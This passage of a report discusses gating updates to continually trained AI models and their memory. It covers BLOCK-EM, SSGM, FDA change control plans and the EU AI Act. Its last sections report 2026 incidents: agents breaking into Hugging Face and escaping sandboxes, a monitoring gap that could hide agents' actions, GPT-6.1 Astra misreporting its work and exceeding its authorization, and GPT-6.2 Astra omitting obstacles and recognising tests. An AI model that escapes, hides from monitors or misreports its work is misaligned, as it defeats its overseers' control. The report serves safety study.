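| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 96.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0 | 96.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 42.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 96.9 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7 | 96.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Against openly harmful data, the older method with a fixed constraint already gave most of the protection. Adapting the penalty helped much more when there was a trigger. The safe model stayed the same throughout each run. If a company used the previous night's version as the safe model for each new update, small departures could add up, as they do when a gate compares each update only with its predecessor.

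Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, target the internal changes that produce misalignment. They first let Llama-3.1-8B become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, and the researchers selected 20 that could cause misbehavior when they strengthened them in the original model and reduce it when they reversed the change in the misaligned one. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty:

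total error = task error + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's strength during training, z₀ is its strength in the original model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, z and z₀ swap places. Movement in the safe direction is not penalized.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty lowered this to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Across six kinds of bad data, a weaker penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average and raised the share of incoherent answers by only 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked for all six kinds of data.

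Those results come from a single pass through the data. When the researchers kept training, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the one they were monitoring did not prevent this. They then searched the retrained model and found other features that could steer its behavior. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the returning misalignment most likely bypassed the blocked features.

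That is a serious weakness for a system that never stops training. The method also needs a misaligned model to find the features, so it works best against a failure the company already knows about. Defenses like these can reduce the number of updates a gate rejects, but the gate still has to test every version.

### Approving what goes into memory

For memory, the equivalent of a gate is a check on every note before the assistant can use it. An assistant might write "this user does not want to confirm actions" into a waiting area, where a person or another program would decide whether to keep, narrow or discard it. Users would soon tire of being asked about every note, and Liang and colleagues' experiments showed that people can't reliably tell from reading a note how it will affect the assistant's behavior. For notes about permissions, the gate could instead test the assistant on a few risky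 tasks with and without the note.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete system called SSGM. It compares each proposed note with a protected set of core facts and rejects any note that contradicts them. When the agent searches its memory, a second check removes notes that are out of date or that the user has no right to see. SSGM also keeps a permanent log of the original interactions and periodically corrects the working memory against it. This is meant to prevent drift, such as "I like mild spicy food" becoming "loves very spicy food" after a few rounds of summarizing.

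The researchers give a simple argument for the periodic corrections. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after T updates can reach Tε. If the system corrects its memory every N updates, the error can grow only to about Nε, plus any error that remains after a correction. With an error of 0.001 per update, the limit after 1,000 updates would be 1 without corrections and 0.05, plus the remaining error, with a correction every 50 updates. But the proof assumes that each correction brings the memory close to the truth, which is hard to do.

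Nobody has tested SSGM yet. Lam and colleagues built no working version and leave three hypotheses for other researchers to test, including that the gates limit drift. They expect the checks to slow the agent down. They also warn that a strict gate may reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address, because they contradict what is already in memory.

The note about skipping confirmation contradicts no fact, so SSGM would accept it unless the core set included a rule such as "always confirm payments". The permanent log could also preserve the conversation that caused the problem, which would conflict with a user's request to delete it.

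A less demanding measure is to stop writing to memory when something looks wrong. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* lists suspending such updates as one possible response to risk that builds up over a long interaction. The assistant could finish its task with the memory it already has, and nothing from the suspicious session would carry over.

### What waiting costs

While an update is held for review, users keep the old model's faults and miss the new one's improvements. If the system learns from use, waiting also weakens the learning, because users react to an older version than the one in training. If Cursor held each Composer checkpoint for two days of review but kept training every five hours, users would be reacting to a version about ten checkpoints behind the one in training. If it trained only as often as it released, it would produce 15 versions a month instead of up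 to 144.

Delay is most dangerous when the update repairs something. If a fix for a security hole is held for seven days, attackers get another seven days to use the hole. Urgent fixes therefore need an emergency route, but people may then use it for ordinary changes. One way to prevent this is to reserve the route for returning to an approved version, removing a permission or switching off a feature, with a full review afterward. Newly trained weights should not qualify, even if the training was meant to improve safety, because repair training made some undamaged Gemma models less safe.

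After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tightened the environments in which it trains and tests its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, this took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

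### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean a review for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another review.

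In its guidance on AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA says such a plan should have three parts. In the first, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. In the second, it sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the performance each new version must reach. In the third, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, compares the changed device with the unchanged one, and considers the effect of all the changes together.

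For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software finds at least as many strokes as before in a fixed set of test cases. If a new version fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Using the software for a different disease would normally require a new review. The software must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later.

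The law includes a protection against cumulative drift. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared, without any changes made under the plan.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain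 in that documentation how it will keep the system in compliance.

Article 43(4) sets no numerical limit on how much a system may change, so much depends on how precisely the provider describes the planned changes. An inspector would learn almost nothing from a description like "The system will improve with use." For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body approves the planned changes in advance, whereas the FDA does so for medical devices.

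Both laws let people review the rules for changing a system once and then apply them to many updates, so frequent updates don't necessarily require equally frequent review meetings. A company could do the same for a coding model. Its plan might allow further training on users' edits with a fixed reward, a maximum number of steps, and a limit on how many refusals the model loses across all updates. A new reward signal, such as the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training, would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

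This is harder for a general assistant than for a stroke detector, which has one task and a measurable error rate. Nobody can list in advance every way an assistant's behavior might go wrong. The European exemption also applies only to high-risk systems, and most chatbots and coding assistants aren't in that category.

### Whether gates hold under pressure

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best available test of whether a company will hold back updates when doing so is expensive. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Some research continued. OpenAI presented the pause as an example of its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but the company itself decides when that commitment applies.

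In September, despite the stronger controls, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI said it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

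The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators from METR and the safety organization Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of October 22 the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

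The release of GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate decision. *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* (Digital Trends) reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and completed more complex work on its own. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorization without checking with the user. On September 28, OpenAI said it had canceled the October launch. The gate worked here because tests found a decline in safety behavior and the company gave up a more capable product before customers received it.

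OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before the stock-market debut of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, and while OpenAI was raising money itself. The timing doesn't prove that competition affected the decision. OpenAI had also added safeguards: it limited the model's help with cyberattacks more strictly and, before using the model more widely inside the company, built a central system that can monitor the model's tasks and stop them.

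But the new model had known faults when OpenAI released it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the accompanying safety document. GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of its reports on its work more often than before, and in early tests it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around its rules. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reliable. OpenAI adjusted its limits on refusals and said it was still investigating the cause of the omissions.

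Leaving out an obstacle is less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 may be much more honest than the canceled version. Infobae gives no rates for these faults, so we can't tell how large the decline was. Still, OpenAI accepted a decline in honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed, before it understood the cause. If OpenAI now compares the next model only with GPT-6.2, the comparison won't show that decline.
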